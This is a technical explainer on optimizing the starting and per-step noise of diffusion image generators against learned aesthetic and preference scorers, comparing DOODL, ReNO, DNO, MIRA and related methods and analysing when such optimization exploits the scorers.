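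They avoided the storage by using a sampler that can run backwards exactly. An ordinary DDIM step can't. It computes x_{t−1} from x_t and the network's prediction at x_t, so anyone who wants to recover x_t from x_{t−1} needs a prediction at the very point they are looking for. EDICT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, gets around this by keeping two copies of the latent, x and y, and updating each with a prediction made from the other:

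x′ = a x_t + b ε_θ(y_t)

y′ = a y_t + b ε_θ(x′)

x_{t−1} = q x′ + (1 − q) y′

y_{t−1} = q y′ + (1 − q) x_{t−1}

The noise schedule determines a and b. The last two lines mix the copies, with q = 0.93, to keep them from drifting apart. To go backwards, the program first undoes the mixing, which takes only arithmetic and gives x′ and y′. It then runs the network on x′ to recover y_t and on y_t to recover x_t. During backpropagation, it recovers the state before each step, recomputes that step's intermediate results, uses them for the gradient and discards them. The memory needed therefore doesn't depend on the number of steps.

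Wallace and colleagues rejected the usual alternative, gradient checkpointing, which stores a few states and recomputes the rest. They argued that at constant memory it would multiply the time for the backward pass by the number of steps. Storing the latent after every step uses slightly more memory but avoids this slowdown, because the program then recomputes each step only once. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so storing 50 of them takes about 3 megabytes. Later work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used checkpointing and needed 15 to 20 gigabytes in total.

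### Keeping the noise usable

Plain gradient ascent did not produce realistic images, so Wallace and colleagues added several safeguards to DOODL. After each update, the program averages the two copies of the latent, because copies that drift apart degrade the image. It then rescales the result to the length of the original random draw, because the optimizer could otherwise raise the score by making the vector much longer or shorter. A Gaussian vector with 16,384 entries almost always has a length within two or three of 128, and the generator was trained only on such vectors at the highest noise level. Rescaling still lets the optimizer turn the vector in any direction, including improbable ones.

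The program takes 16 random crops of the image, most of them nearly as large as the whole picture, runs the scorer on each, and averages the loss. A pixel pattern that raises the score only at one exact position and scale then has little effect on the average, while a better composition or a clearer subject raises the score in most crops.

Clipping limits each entry of the gradient to a magnitude of 0.001, so that one unstable gradient, after passing through 50 steps, cannot move the latent far. The program also adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 after each update. This is ten times the clipping limit, but the updates use momentum, which accumulates gradients that keep pointing the same way. Over 50 updates, a consistent gradient can move an entry by about 0.4, while the random noise moves it by about 0.07. The added noise makes it harder to settle on an image that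 scores well only for one precise value of the starting noise.

### Meaningful changes and adversarial ones

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, that can completely change a neural network's output. Wallace and colleagues argue that gradients on pixels tend to produce such perturbations, while gradients on a generator's latents produce visible changes that serve the goal. They based this on experience with GANs, an older type of generator, where the decoder seemed to act as a regularizer, and they expected the same of diffusion models.

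The two-dimensional example partly supports the argument, since the generator reduces movement in the direction its images rarely vary but doesn't eliminate it. If the score were x₁ + 500x₂, each update of the noise would move the point by ℓ(1, 5), mostly in the thin direction again. Adversarial directions are those in which a scorer is extremely steep. Whether the generator's damping outweighs that steepness depends on the two networks, so the argument needs empirical evidence for each pair of generator and scorer.

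Some of DOODL's results suggest that optimizing the starting noise does more than produce adversarial images. Wallace and colleagues used classifiers to make Stable Diffusion draw bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models that it could not draw from their names alone. They then measured how far the images were from real photographs of each class, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses features from a separate network. The distance fell by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft. With one-step guidance by the same classifiers, it rose by 6.1%, 0.27% and 13.7%. Adversarial images would have satisfied the classifier without coming closer to the photographs. The improvements are small, though, especially for aircraft.

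The strongest counterexample is an experiment in which Dou and colleagues set out to find adversarial images and fooled an image classifier by changing only the starting noise, a space that was supposed to exclude such images. Together, the results suggest that gradients on the noise can produce either kind of change, and that optimizing the noise does not by itself protect a scorer from being fooled.

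### DOODL with an aesthetic predictor

Wallace and colleagues also used a linear aesthetic predictor like LAION's. Their loss was the distance between the predicted rating and a target, which was 10 (the top of the scale) to make an image more attractive or 1 to make it uglier.

The main test of DOODL was editing 96 random photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. EDICT, run backwards, found noise that reproduces each photograph, and DOODL then optimized that noise. Five people judged whether each edited photograph had kept its content and become more appealing. DOODL succeeded clearly more often than one-step guidance did at either of the two strengths tested, and this held for all three levels of agreement required among the judges.

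The second test used new images generated from eight prompts, such as "a river at sunrise", with 16 starting noises each. Ten people compared each result with the image from the unoptimized noise. DOODL won 58% of the 128 comparisons, drew 11% and lost 31%. Against one-step guidance, it won 48% and lost 45%. That is a difference of about four images, which could easily be chance.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to vivid colours and strong contrast, which a rough gradient can produce as well as an exact one. They also report that DOODL warped the content more often than one-step guidance did, so in this test its more accurate gradient brought more distortion without a clear gain in appeal. They don't say whether the warped images scored higher than the others, so the warping could come from the scorer or from noise that had become improbable.

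### One-step generators

DOODL was too slow for ordinary use. Eyring and colleagues timed it at 24 seconds per iteration on Stable Diffusion 2.1, or 20 minutes per image. Their method, ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization), uses one-step generators, so the gradient passes through the denoising network only once. This saves time and memory and avoids vanishing or exploding gradients.

Eyring and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of four scores:

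1.0 × ImageReward + 5.0 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × PickScore + 1.0 × CLIPScore

The weights compensate for the scorers' different ranges. PickScore is usually between 20 and 30, and HPSv2 between 0.2 and 0.4. The objective also includes a mild penalty on noise of an unusual length. Each image gets 50 iterations of gradient ascent with momentum. Before each update, the program limits the gradient to a length of 0.1 and multiplies it by a step size of 5, or 10 for the largest images. With a step size of 5, one gradient adds at most 0.5 to the movement of a vector about 128 long, and the final image usually keeps recognizable details of the first one. The program returns the image with the highest total score from the whole run, which may not be the last one.

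On one A100 graphics card, ReNO takes 20 seconds and 15 gigabytes of memory with SD-Turbo, and 50 seconds and 39 gigabytes with HyperSDXL, which makes larger images. When Eyring and colleagues had ReNO optimize only CLIPScore, as DOODL had, it took 10 seconds and raised CLIPScore by 0.12, compared with DOODL's 0.03. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the two methods used different versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but ReNO was more than a hundred times faster.

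The images were then evaluated with tests that were not part of the objective. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the objects the prompt asks for, in the right numbers, colours and positions. T2I-CompBench includes prompts that assign a colour, shape or texture to each of several objects, and checks the results by asking BLIP questions about the image.

| Test, SD-Turbo | Without ReNO | With ReNO |
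|---|---|---|
| GenEval, average | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| GenEval, position | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.57 | 0.75 |

GenEval is the more independent of the two tests. T2I-CompBench's judge and ImageReward both use BLIP, so an image that gets an undeserved high score from ImageReward might get one from the judge for the same reason. GenEval's object detector has no such connection, and GenEval scores also improved by a large amount. Position scores hardly improved, which fits the suspicion of Eyring and colleagues that the scorers have trouble with complex arrangements. SDXL-Turbo and HyperSDXL both reached 0.65 on GenEval with ReNO, although they are about three times the size of SD-Turbo, so the scorers may have become the limiting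 factor.

Eyring and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare pairs of images for slightly more than 1,000 prompts, with hundreds of different people judging each pair of models. The workers preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77% of comparisons, and to Stable Diffusion XL with 50 steps in more than 60%. They preferred HyperSDXL with ReNO to Stable Diffusion 3, then a leading proprietary model, in 54%. The preference was stronger for looks than for fidelity to the prompt. Eyring and colleagues caution that such studies can be noisy.

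A higher score is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking. In this experiment, the scores and the results from an unrelated detector both improved, and human judges usually preferred the optimized images. The conditions were favourable, since one-step generators produce visible artifacts, leaving much room for improvement, the run was short and the four scorers could partly correct each other. The averages also hide individual failures, because ReNO did not beat plain SD-Turbo in 23% of comparisons, and neither GenEval nor an overall preference shows what went wrong in those images.

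### What the improvement theorem covers

The white duck in the first section came from a method called Direct Noise Optimization, or DNO. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, the retitled version of their paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, prove that each update improves the expected score. Write f(z) for the score of the image that z produces. The theorem assumes that f is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two noise vectors. With z_t for the noise after t updates, it states that

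E[f(z_{t+1})] ≥ E[f(z_t)] + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) · E‖∇f(z_t)‖²

The proof uses L-smoothness, which guarantees that a move by d changes the value of f by at least ∇f · d − (L/2)‖d‖². The first term is the linear estimate of the change, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The update moves by d = ℓ∇f, so the gain is at least ℓ‖∇f‖² − (L/2)ℓ²‖∇f‖². This is positive if ℓ is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed gain is largest at ℓ = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f‖²/(2L).

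This theorem holds for any smooth scorer, whether it is PickScore, average brightness or a network with random weights, so it does not guarantee better images. If the scorer rates neon colours too highly, for example, the theorem guarantees steady progress towards them.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to check. Nobody knows L for a preference model applied after 50 denoising steps. Tang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the map from noise to image looks smooth in practice, but *MIRA* (2025) gives examples in which tiny changes to the starting noise produce markedly different images. If such jumps are common, L is very large and the safe step size is very small. Tang and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

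They also work out three cases in which improvement stops. In the first, the image has reached a local peak of the score. In the second, changes to the noise no longer change the image, often because the image lies at the edge of what the generator can make. In the third, the noise still affects the image, but small changes to it move the image only in directions perpendicular to the slope of the score. Their example is a generator that places points on a horizontal line, with a score equal to the point's height. Moving a point off the line could raise the score, but no small change to the noise would do that.

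In the last two cases, a perfect generator would keep the images within the training distribution, but a trained one may not. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure in their ring experiment to noise vectors so improbable that the network had never learned to handle them.

### Optimizing the noise of every step

DOODL and ReNO optimize only the starting noise. Tang and colleagues use an SDE sampler and also optimize the noise it adds at every step. With 50 steps, this raises the number of values to optimize from 16,384 to more than 800,000.

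One might expect the larger problem to be slower, but Tang and colleagues found that the score rose considerably faster per update, both on the ring and with the LAION predictor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their explanation is finer control. The starting noise affects the finished image only through all 50 steps, so any change to a detail has to work its way through the whole chain. Noise that enters at step 40 can change a detail after the composition has settled. The theorem points the same way, because the guaranteed gain depends on the squared length of the gradient, and every additional noise vector contributes its own share. (This assumes that L does not grow as well.)

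They also show that the SDE version's best possible score is at least as high as the ODE version's. If the fresh noise in an SDE sampler equals the noise that the ODE sampler calculates at each step, the two samplers produce exactly the same image. The SDE version can therefore reach every image that the ODE version can. This comparison of best possible scores doesn't by itself explain the speed.

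The extra freedom weakens the argument for optimizing noise. Noise added in the last few steps goes through little denoising afterward, so changing it is almost like changing the finished latent directly, and the generator has fewer chances to make the result plausible. An optimizer can also choose the SDE noise without regard to the current latent, whereas an ODE sampler calculates its noise from that latent.

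The scores rise substantially. The table gives averages over 1,000 random starts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps on one A800 graphics card. Each column comes from separate runs that optimized the scorer named in that column, with a penalty on improbable noise.

| Time per image | LAION aesthetic predictor | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, no optimization | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
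| 1 minute | 5.754 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| 3 minutes | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| 5 minutes | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

Using fewer sampling steps makes each iteration faster. With 20 steps instead of 50, the aesthetic score reached 6.773 in one minute. Tang and colleagues show attractive examples but, unlike Eyring and colleagues, they didn't ask people to judge the images, so the table measures only how well the method optimizes the scorers. An aesthetic score of 8.587 is far above the 5 that LAION required for its training subset, and the predictor may have been trained on few comparable images.

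### Newer generators and learned corrections

ReNO also works on FLUX-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter generator from 2024, where it raised the GenEval average from 0.64 to 0.72, above the 0.68 of the larger-budget FLUX-dev. The gain is smaller than for SD-Turbo, as expected for a generator that starts out better.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 uses generators with one or a few steps. *CARINOX* (2025) runs gradient ascent from several starting noises, since a single start can get stuck at a poor local maximum. It also clips each scorer's gradient before summing them, so that the scorer with the largest gradient doesn't determine the update direction alone. *Personalize at Test Time* applies DNO to scorers fitted to individual users and optimizes only the starting noise of an ODE sampler. These scorers are trained on much less data than PickScore.

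Other methods avoid gradients. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) searches for good starting noise using only the scores, which avoids the memory and computation required to backpropagate through a whole sampler. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) does the same but restricts the search to the low-frequency parts of the noise.

Other methods train a network to improve the starting noise, so generating an image requires no search. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn a better distribution of starting noise and reports that gains are largest with few sampling steps. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) introduces LeNO, which trains a network to predict a correction to each noise vector from the vector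 and the prompt, and applies it to SDXL-Turbo and SANA-Sprint.

During training, the program takes one prompt and one starting noise, and draws a group of random corrections around the network's current prediction. It adds each correction to the noise, rescales the sum to the original length, generates an image and scores it. The network learns to favour the corrections that scored above the group's average. Training needs no gradient from the generator or the scorer. A penalty on the size of the predicted correction limits how far the new noise can stray from a Gaussian distribution.

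The correction has to depend on the individual noise vector. Kim and colleagues show, for a simplified version of the objective, that the best correction follows the direction that locally raises the score, and that this direction differs between noise vectors. A single correction for a whole prompt could only follow the average of these directions, which would cancel much of the gain.

In a toy problem, searching separately for each sample took 960 runs of the generator and reached average scores of 0.90 and 0.83 under two conditions. LeNO reached 0.84 and 0.86 with a single correction. On images, Kim and colleagues report higher target scores with quality and variety largely preserved. But learning the corrections carries a different risk, because a trained network can learn a scorer's weakness once and exploit it on every prompt, while gradient ascent has to find it again for every image.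 LeNO's correction network is also a copy of the generator's architecture with small trainable additions, so the method has much in common with reward fine-tuning even though the generator stays frozen.

### Scoring latents without decoding them

Once the generator needs only one step, decoding and scoring take up a large part of each iteration. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) removed the decoder from the loop by training a version of CLIP that takes the latent as input. They trained it on 2.7 billion pairs of encoded images and captions. On the ImageNet classification test, the larger of their two models classified 73.5% of images correctly, the same as the best ordinary CLIP model of similar size.

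Becker and colleagues used Latent-CLIP with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo, either taking its similarity score directly or fine-tuning it on the Pick-a-Pic choices to get a latent counterpart of PickScore. With a single scorer, the time per image fell from 11.59 to 9.11 seconds, about 21%. They report that the images did as well on GenEval and T2I-CompBench as those optimized with ordinary CLIP scorers.

The larger model took about four days to train on 256 A100 cards, and it works only with generators that share SDXL's autoencoder. It was also trained on encoded photographs, whereas an optimizer gives it latents from a generator. Becker and colleagues checked whether this matters by running the smaller model on generated latents, both directly and after decoding and re-encoding them. Accuracy was 81.7% and 82.0% respectively, so ordinary generated latents are not a problem. Optimized latents are harder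 because a scorer that never sees pixels cannot directly detect an artifact that appears only in decoding, although the benchmark results suggest that this is not a serious problem at 50 iterations.

Latent scorers can also rate an image before it is finished. *LatSearch* (2026) trains one for video, where decoding takes especially heavy computation. Each partly denoised latent gets a training label based on the finished video's scores and on how similar the latent already is to the final one. The search can then compare candidates midway and continue denoising the promising ones. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* creates its training data more simply, by encoding the Pick-a-Pic images and adding noise. It uses the scorer to fine-tune a generator, but because the scorer reads noisy latents directly, it could also guide single images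 without the one-step estimate.

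## Whether staying close to the training distribution prevents exploitation

Noise optimization leaves the generator's weights alone, so any damage has to come through the noise. That suggests a simple safeguard, which is to keep the optimized noise looking like an ordinary random draw. Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated one-step generator with frozen weights should not show reward hacking as long as the noise stays near its original distribution. Tang and colleagues base a regularizer for 50-step sampling on much the same reasoning, which has four steps:

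1. A generator makes sound images from typical Gaussian noise, because its training used such noise.
2. Optimization pushes the noise into regions that random draws almost never reach.
3. In those regions the generator makes errors, and the scorer overrates the faulty images.
4. Keeping the noise typical therefore keeps the images sound.

The opening claim is too strong. With ordinary random noise, SD-Turbo scored only 0.38 on GenEval's counting prompts. Because the generator was trained on Gaussian noise, typical noise should produce its usual images, including its usual mistakes. Keeping the noise typical can therefore, at best, prevent failures that the generator doesn't already have.

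### What typical noise looks like

In ordinary noise for Stable Diffusion, each of the 16,384 entries is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The square of each entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length of the whole vector has mean 16,384 and standard deviation 181. The length is therefore about 128, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

The probability density is nevertheless highest at the zero vector, where it is about 10³⁵⁵⁸ times the density at length 128. Random draws don't land near zero because there is so little space there. In d dimensions, the space at length r grows as r^(d−1), and this growth outweighs the fall in density up to a length of about 128. A length near 100 is about 10³⁷⁰ times less likely than one near 128.

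The noise density is highest at zero, but typical noise lies in a thin shell far from there. A regularizer that only maximized the density would pull the noise towards zero. Tang and colleagues tried all-zero noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the image contained nothing recognizable.

### Checking the length

ReNO's regularizer uses the distribution of the length. Multiplying the density by the available space gives r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2), and the logarithm of this is the term that Eyring and colleagues add to the weighted scores:

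K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

K is highest at a length of √(d−1), just under 128, and is about 1 lower at 129 and about 4 lower at 130. Like DOODL's rescaling, K keeps the length close to normal.

But K depends only on the length of ε, so its gradient points along ε and can change the vector's length but not its direction. A vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly 128 and passes the check, although no random draw would look like that. DOODL's rescaling also allows such vectors, since any nonzero vector can be rescaled to length 128.

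In a less extreme case, Tang and colleagues drew a quarter of the noise at random and repeated it four times to fill the vector. This vector's length is usually within three of its expected value, so it would pass or nearly pass a length check, yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 made a poor image from it. Eyring and colleagues themselves suspect that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves its average away from zero, and K cannot detect either change once the length is right.

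Eyring and colleagues illustrate the safeguard with HyperSDXL and a simple objective that raises one colour channel and lowers the other two. The optimization first changed the colour of a car and then began to change the background, but the image did not become a solid block of red or blue. They attribute this to the trained generator and to noise that stayed in distribution. The short run may also explain it, since they found about 10 updates sufficient. Elsewhere they say that finding the true optimum would be undesirable because it could be an adversarial image that exploits the scorers. They would not need to avoid the optimum if typical noise were enough to prevent exploitation.

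### Checking the mean and covariance

Tang and colleagues check more than the length. They cut the noise vector into m short subvectors zᵢ with k entries each and calculate two quantities:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

M₁ is the length of the average subvector, which should be close to zero. M₂ measures how far the subvectors' second moments are from the identity matrix I, the value expected for independent entries with variance 1. Standard results on high-dimensional Gaussians limit how often a random draw produces values this large:

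p₁ = min{2 exp(−m M₁² / 2k), 1}

p₂ = min{2 exp(−(m/2) · max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}²), 1}

(The paper prints max where these formulas have the outer min. Taken literally, that would give every vector a bound of at least 1, and no vector would fail.)

With k = 2, a latent splits into 8,192 pairs. The vector of ones has the right length, but its average pair is (1, 1), so M₁² = 2 and p₁ = 2 exp(−4096). An ordinary draw has an M₁ of about 0.016 and a p₁ of about 1. The zero vector has the right mean, but its M₂ is 1, which gives p₂ ≈ 2 exp(−651). Together, the two checks reject both vectors.

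The order of the entries doesn't affect a vector's probability under a standard Gaussian, so Tang and colleagues also apply the checks to randomly shuffled copies. Their regularized objective is

maximize s(p, M_θ(z, p)) + γ E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where the average runs over random shuffles, 100 of them per update, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Typical noise has bounds near 1 and pays almost nothing. For monitoring, they use an indicator called P(z), the lowest bound found across 100 shuffles. In an experiment that made white animals darker, k = 1 worked less well than k = 2 or 10, which they explain by its failure to check covariance. Using k = 100 also worked poorly, probably because it leaves too few subvectors for the bounds to be precise.

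Because the penalty is averaged over shuffles, it depends on which values occur in the noise but not on where they occur. Sorting an ordinary draw from smallest to largest produces a smooth ramp from about −4 to 4 with exactly the same penalty. The repeated quarter gave a poor image even though each value in that vector was an ordinary Gaussian draw, which suggests that arrangement affects the generator's output.

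### Turning a black duck white

The evidence that improbable noise causes damage comes mainly from Tang and colleagues' experiments with brightness. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for black animals while optimizing for brightness, measured as the average pixel value, and for white animals while optimizing for darkness. Because the reward conflicts with the prompt, failure is easy to see as a change in the animal's colour. They ran 1,000 random starts with and without the regularizer, and used CLIPScore and a second image-text matching score to measure whether the images still matched the prompts.

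Without the regularizer, P(z) fell as the black duck from the first section turned white. P(z) was already close to zero after about 20 of the 50 updates, when the duck looked blue. With the regularizer, the reward rose somewhat more slowly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout.

A slower optimizer would also do less damage, so Tang and colleagues compared example images with almost the same reward. The animals in the unregularized images were still more likely to have the wrong colour. This is good evidence that the regularizer does more than slow the optimizer down, at least for this reward.

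In the regularized images, the rabbit stayed black and the background became purely bright instead. Tang and colleagues present this as a benefit, because users sometimes want such backgrounds and cannot get them from the base model by prompting alone. But it is a problem for the safety argument, because regularized noise still produced images that the base model rarely makes.

The regularizer mattered less for actual human-preference scorers. With the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, P(z) fell much more slowly even without the regularizer, and Tang and colleagues reduced γ from 1 to 0.1. When the LAION predictor was the target, the regularizer still kept the other two scorers' ratings from falling. Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the LAION predictor itself, which they say gives low scores to images far from the training distribution.

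Another explanation is that P(z) is well suited to detecting brightness. A reward for average brightness pushes every part of the image in the same direction, which can easily shift the mean of the noise. A preference model may reward contrast or detail, which raises some entries of the noise and lowers others, so the changes largely cancel in the mean. If so, a slow fall in P(z) would not show that the noise has stayed typical in the ways that affect the score.

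### How typical-looking noise can be extremely improbable

The checks can miss a small change to every entry of an ordinary draw. Adding 0.1 to each entry in the left half of the latent and subtracting 0.1 from each entry in the right half leaves the mean unchanged. The length rises from 128 to about 128.6, less than one standard deviation, and the average squared entry rises from 1 to 1.01. ReNO's K falls by about 0.4, and DNO's bounds barely change.

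Yet the vector has moved by 0.1 × 128 = 12.8, entirely along the direction that contrasts left with right. For random noise, the position along any direction chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 1, so a contrast this large occurs in roughly one in 10³⁷ draws. Under ReNO's limit on the gradient, the vector could move that far within 26 updates if all the gradients pointed the same way.

Strong optimization moved the samples about as far in the earlier two-dimensional example, where the shift was obvious. In 16,384 dimensions, a shift of that size is easy to miss because it adds little to the length of a vector that is already 128 long.

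More checks would catch particular patterns, such as a left-right contrast, but no list of checks can cover every direction. Each random draw lies about 128 standard deviations from the mean along its own direction, so a test that rejected extreme values in every direction would reject all noise. The directions in a usable test must therefore be fixed in advance, and an optimizer following the scorer can move in a direction that isn't tested.

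*MIRA* tests DNO with the noise regularizer on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the target and 45 animal prompts. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.367 to 9.044, but some images no longer matched their prompts, including one that should have shown a fly. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred DNO's images to the unsteered ones in only 42% of comparisons. The regularizer penalizes improbable noise, but at the strength used it did not prevent these failures.

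### MIRA's objection to constraints on noise

The MIRA team's theoretical objection is that two noise vectors can lie close together and still produce very different images. Their proof uses a toy sampler with one number in place of an image:

x_{t−1} = θ x_t + fresh noise

If θ is greater than 1, each step magnifies the difference between two starting values. After many steps, the KL divergence between the two distributions of finished "images" approaches

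(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.04 nats at θ = 3 and 50 nats at θ = 100. No single bound therefore holds for every possible generator. The proof doesn't say how strongly Stable Diffusion magnifies differences, although the team's example images suggest that small changes can matter.

The objection applies to methods that limit how far the noise moves, such as LeNO, which penalizes the size of its corrections. DNO's regularizer instead tests whether the noise looks typical and lets it move any distance. Two independent random draws in a Stable Diffusion latent are about 181 apart, and each produces an ordinary image. A tiny change that turns one ordinary image into another is also harmless. Refuting Tang and colleagues' argument requires typical-looking noise that produces an unsound image,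 and the optimized animal pictures are better evidence that such noise exists than the proof is.

### A penalty on the images

*MIRA* proposes to constrain the images themselves. The intended objective subtracts from the score a penalty

β KL(images from z ‖ images from z₀)

where z₀ is the noise before optimization and z the noise after it. The reference is thus the output from one particular starting noise, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the optimized images with everything the base model can make.

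This divergence is too hard to calculate for images, so the program minimizes a substitute:

−s(p, x₀) + β Σ_t σ_t² (‖g_t(z₀)‖² − ‖g_t(z)‖²)

Here g_t(z) is the network's estimate of the log-density gradient at step t of the run starting from z, and σ_t is the size of the random noise added in that step.

To derive the substitute, the appendix first bounds the divergence between finished images by the divergence between complete denoising runs, which is at least as large because the finished image is only one part of a run. Each step of a run follows a Gaussian distribution, so its log-probability is −‖x_t − μ_t‖² / 2σ_t² plus a constant, where μ_t is the mean the network predicts for that step. The appendix then replaces ‖x_t − μ_t‖ with σ_t² times the length of the log-density gradient. This turns the divergence into half the sum above, and β absorbs the factor of one half.

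A KL divergence is useful as a penalty because it can never be negative. The last replacement loses this property because a difference of squared lengths can have either sign. If the weighted sum of squared lengths is 100 for z₀ and 120 for z, the "penalty" is −20β, and the optimizer gains by moving away from z₀.

The algorithm makes this worse by calculating the sum for z₀ once and treating it as a constant, so the penalty always pushes the other sum upward and never pulls the noise back to its starting point. The MIRA paper reports small negative values of the estimated drift and attributes them to sampling variance. Sampling variance may have contributed, but the formula allows negative values even with unlimited samples.

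An exact calculation of the intended bound is possible when only the starting noise is optimized and each state depends only on the one before it. The runs from z and z₀ then follow different distributions only in their first step. All later factors cancel, and the divergence between complete runs is

‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / 2σ²

where μ is the mean after the first step and σ the size of the fresh noise in it. This is never negative and is zero at z = z₀. But it is simply a squared distance between the two noise vectors after one step of denoising, which makes it much like the noise constraints that the MIRA team set out to replace.

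When the program also optimizes the noise of every later step, as in the team's comparisons with DNO, no randomness remains. Each set of noise vectors gives exactly one image, and the KL divergence between any two different images is infinite. MIRA's penalty in those experiments therefore does not approximate a KL divergence between images.

The log-density gradient is a rescaled version of the network's noise prediction, so the penalty, like ReNO's K, depends on the length of a vector but not its direction. It may still discourage some degenerate images, such as a completely black frame, but that has to be shown by experiments because it doesn't follow from the derivation.

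### How much MIRA helps

The MIRA paper measured drift, the distance between the optimized images and the base model's usual ones, in two ways. One was its own estimate, which grew steadily under DNO and stayed near zero under MIRA. This is weak evidence by itself, because MIRA was minimizing that estimate.

The other measure, CMMD, is more independent. It compares the CLIP features of two sets of images. The reference set contained 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 for each animal prompt. The distance from that set was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's.

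MIRA had also raised the score far less than DNO, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The table gives the average score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to DNO's. Each row comes from runs that optimized the reward named in that row.

| Reward | No steering | DNO with regularizer | MIRA | GPT-4o prefers MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.367 | 9.044 | 5.646 | 80.0% |
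| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.945 | 0.805 | 77.8% |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 1.044 | 0.894 | 64.4% |

On the aesthetic predictor, MIRA achieved 8% of DNO's gain. An optimizer that raises the score so little will barely change the images, whether or not its penalty is good. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 unsteered images gave a better average score than MIRA, 6.111, in a third of the time. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO passed MIRA's score after one minute, so a fairer test would have stopped DNO at that point and compared the two sets of images.

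The LAION predictor is a linear function of CLIP features, so its average score can't rise much unless those features shift. CMMD is also computed from CLIP features, so it will tend to register that shift whether the images get better or worse.

The team also found that DNO's score rose with more sampling steps, while MIRA's stayed almost flat. They interpret DNO's rise as a sign of reward hacking. But in this form of DNO, more steps mean more noise vectors to optimize, which would raise the score whether the images got better or worse.

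The results on brightness and darkness are more favourable to MIRA, which achieved 87% and 84% of DNO's gains while GPT-4o still preferred its images. In the paper's examples, DNO optimized for darkness produced almost completely black pictures in which the requested white cat had disappeared, while MIRA kept the cat visible. Because the two methods' scores were similar, MIRA's advantage can't come mainly from weak optimization. However, GPT-4o's preference partly reflects its instructions, which told it to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened or completely black or white images.

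The human studies used 100 anonymous volunteers and 50 images. For each pair of images, the volunteers chose the one they would rather receive for the prompt. An answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a win for each method.

| Generator and scorer | Compared with | Preference for MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAION aesthetic predictor | DNO | 80.30% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
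| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is clear evidence of exploitation. Volunteers preferred MIRA's images, which had an average aesthetic score of about 5.6, to DNO's, which averaged about 9.0 even with DNO's regularizer active. The result is weaker evidence that MIRA's penalty helps, because the volunteers might have liked unsteered images or images from a shorter DNO run just as much. They never compared MIRA's images with unsteered ones. GPT-4o did, and it chose MIRA's in 60% of comparisons when the aesthetic predictor was the reward.

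On Stable Diffusion XL, the preference for MIRA over DNO was much smaller. The generator, the scorer and the prompts all changed between the two studies, so the cause is unclear. A stronger generator may be harder to push into bad images, or HPSv2 may reward bad images less than the LAION predictor does.

A larger β makes MIRA safer in the darkness experiments, raising CLIPScore but lowering the reward. The team acknowledges that stopping the optimization earlier has the same effect. Their experiments therefore do not show how much the penalty helps beyond a well-chosen stopping point when the target is a learned scorer.

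### Flaws that are already in distribution

Even a perfect constraint on the noise or the images would not stop a scorer from overrating pictures that the base model already makes. Tang and colleagues set this form of reward hacking aside in their analysis. Six-fingered hands, for example, are a common mistake of image generators and can come from typical noise. Hong and colleagues found that existing scorers don't reliably mark down malformed images, so a picture with a six-fingered hand but attractive colours and lighting may score higher than a plainer one with a correct hand. No measure of distance from the base model would detect the error.

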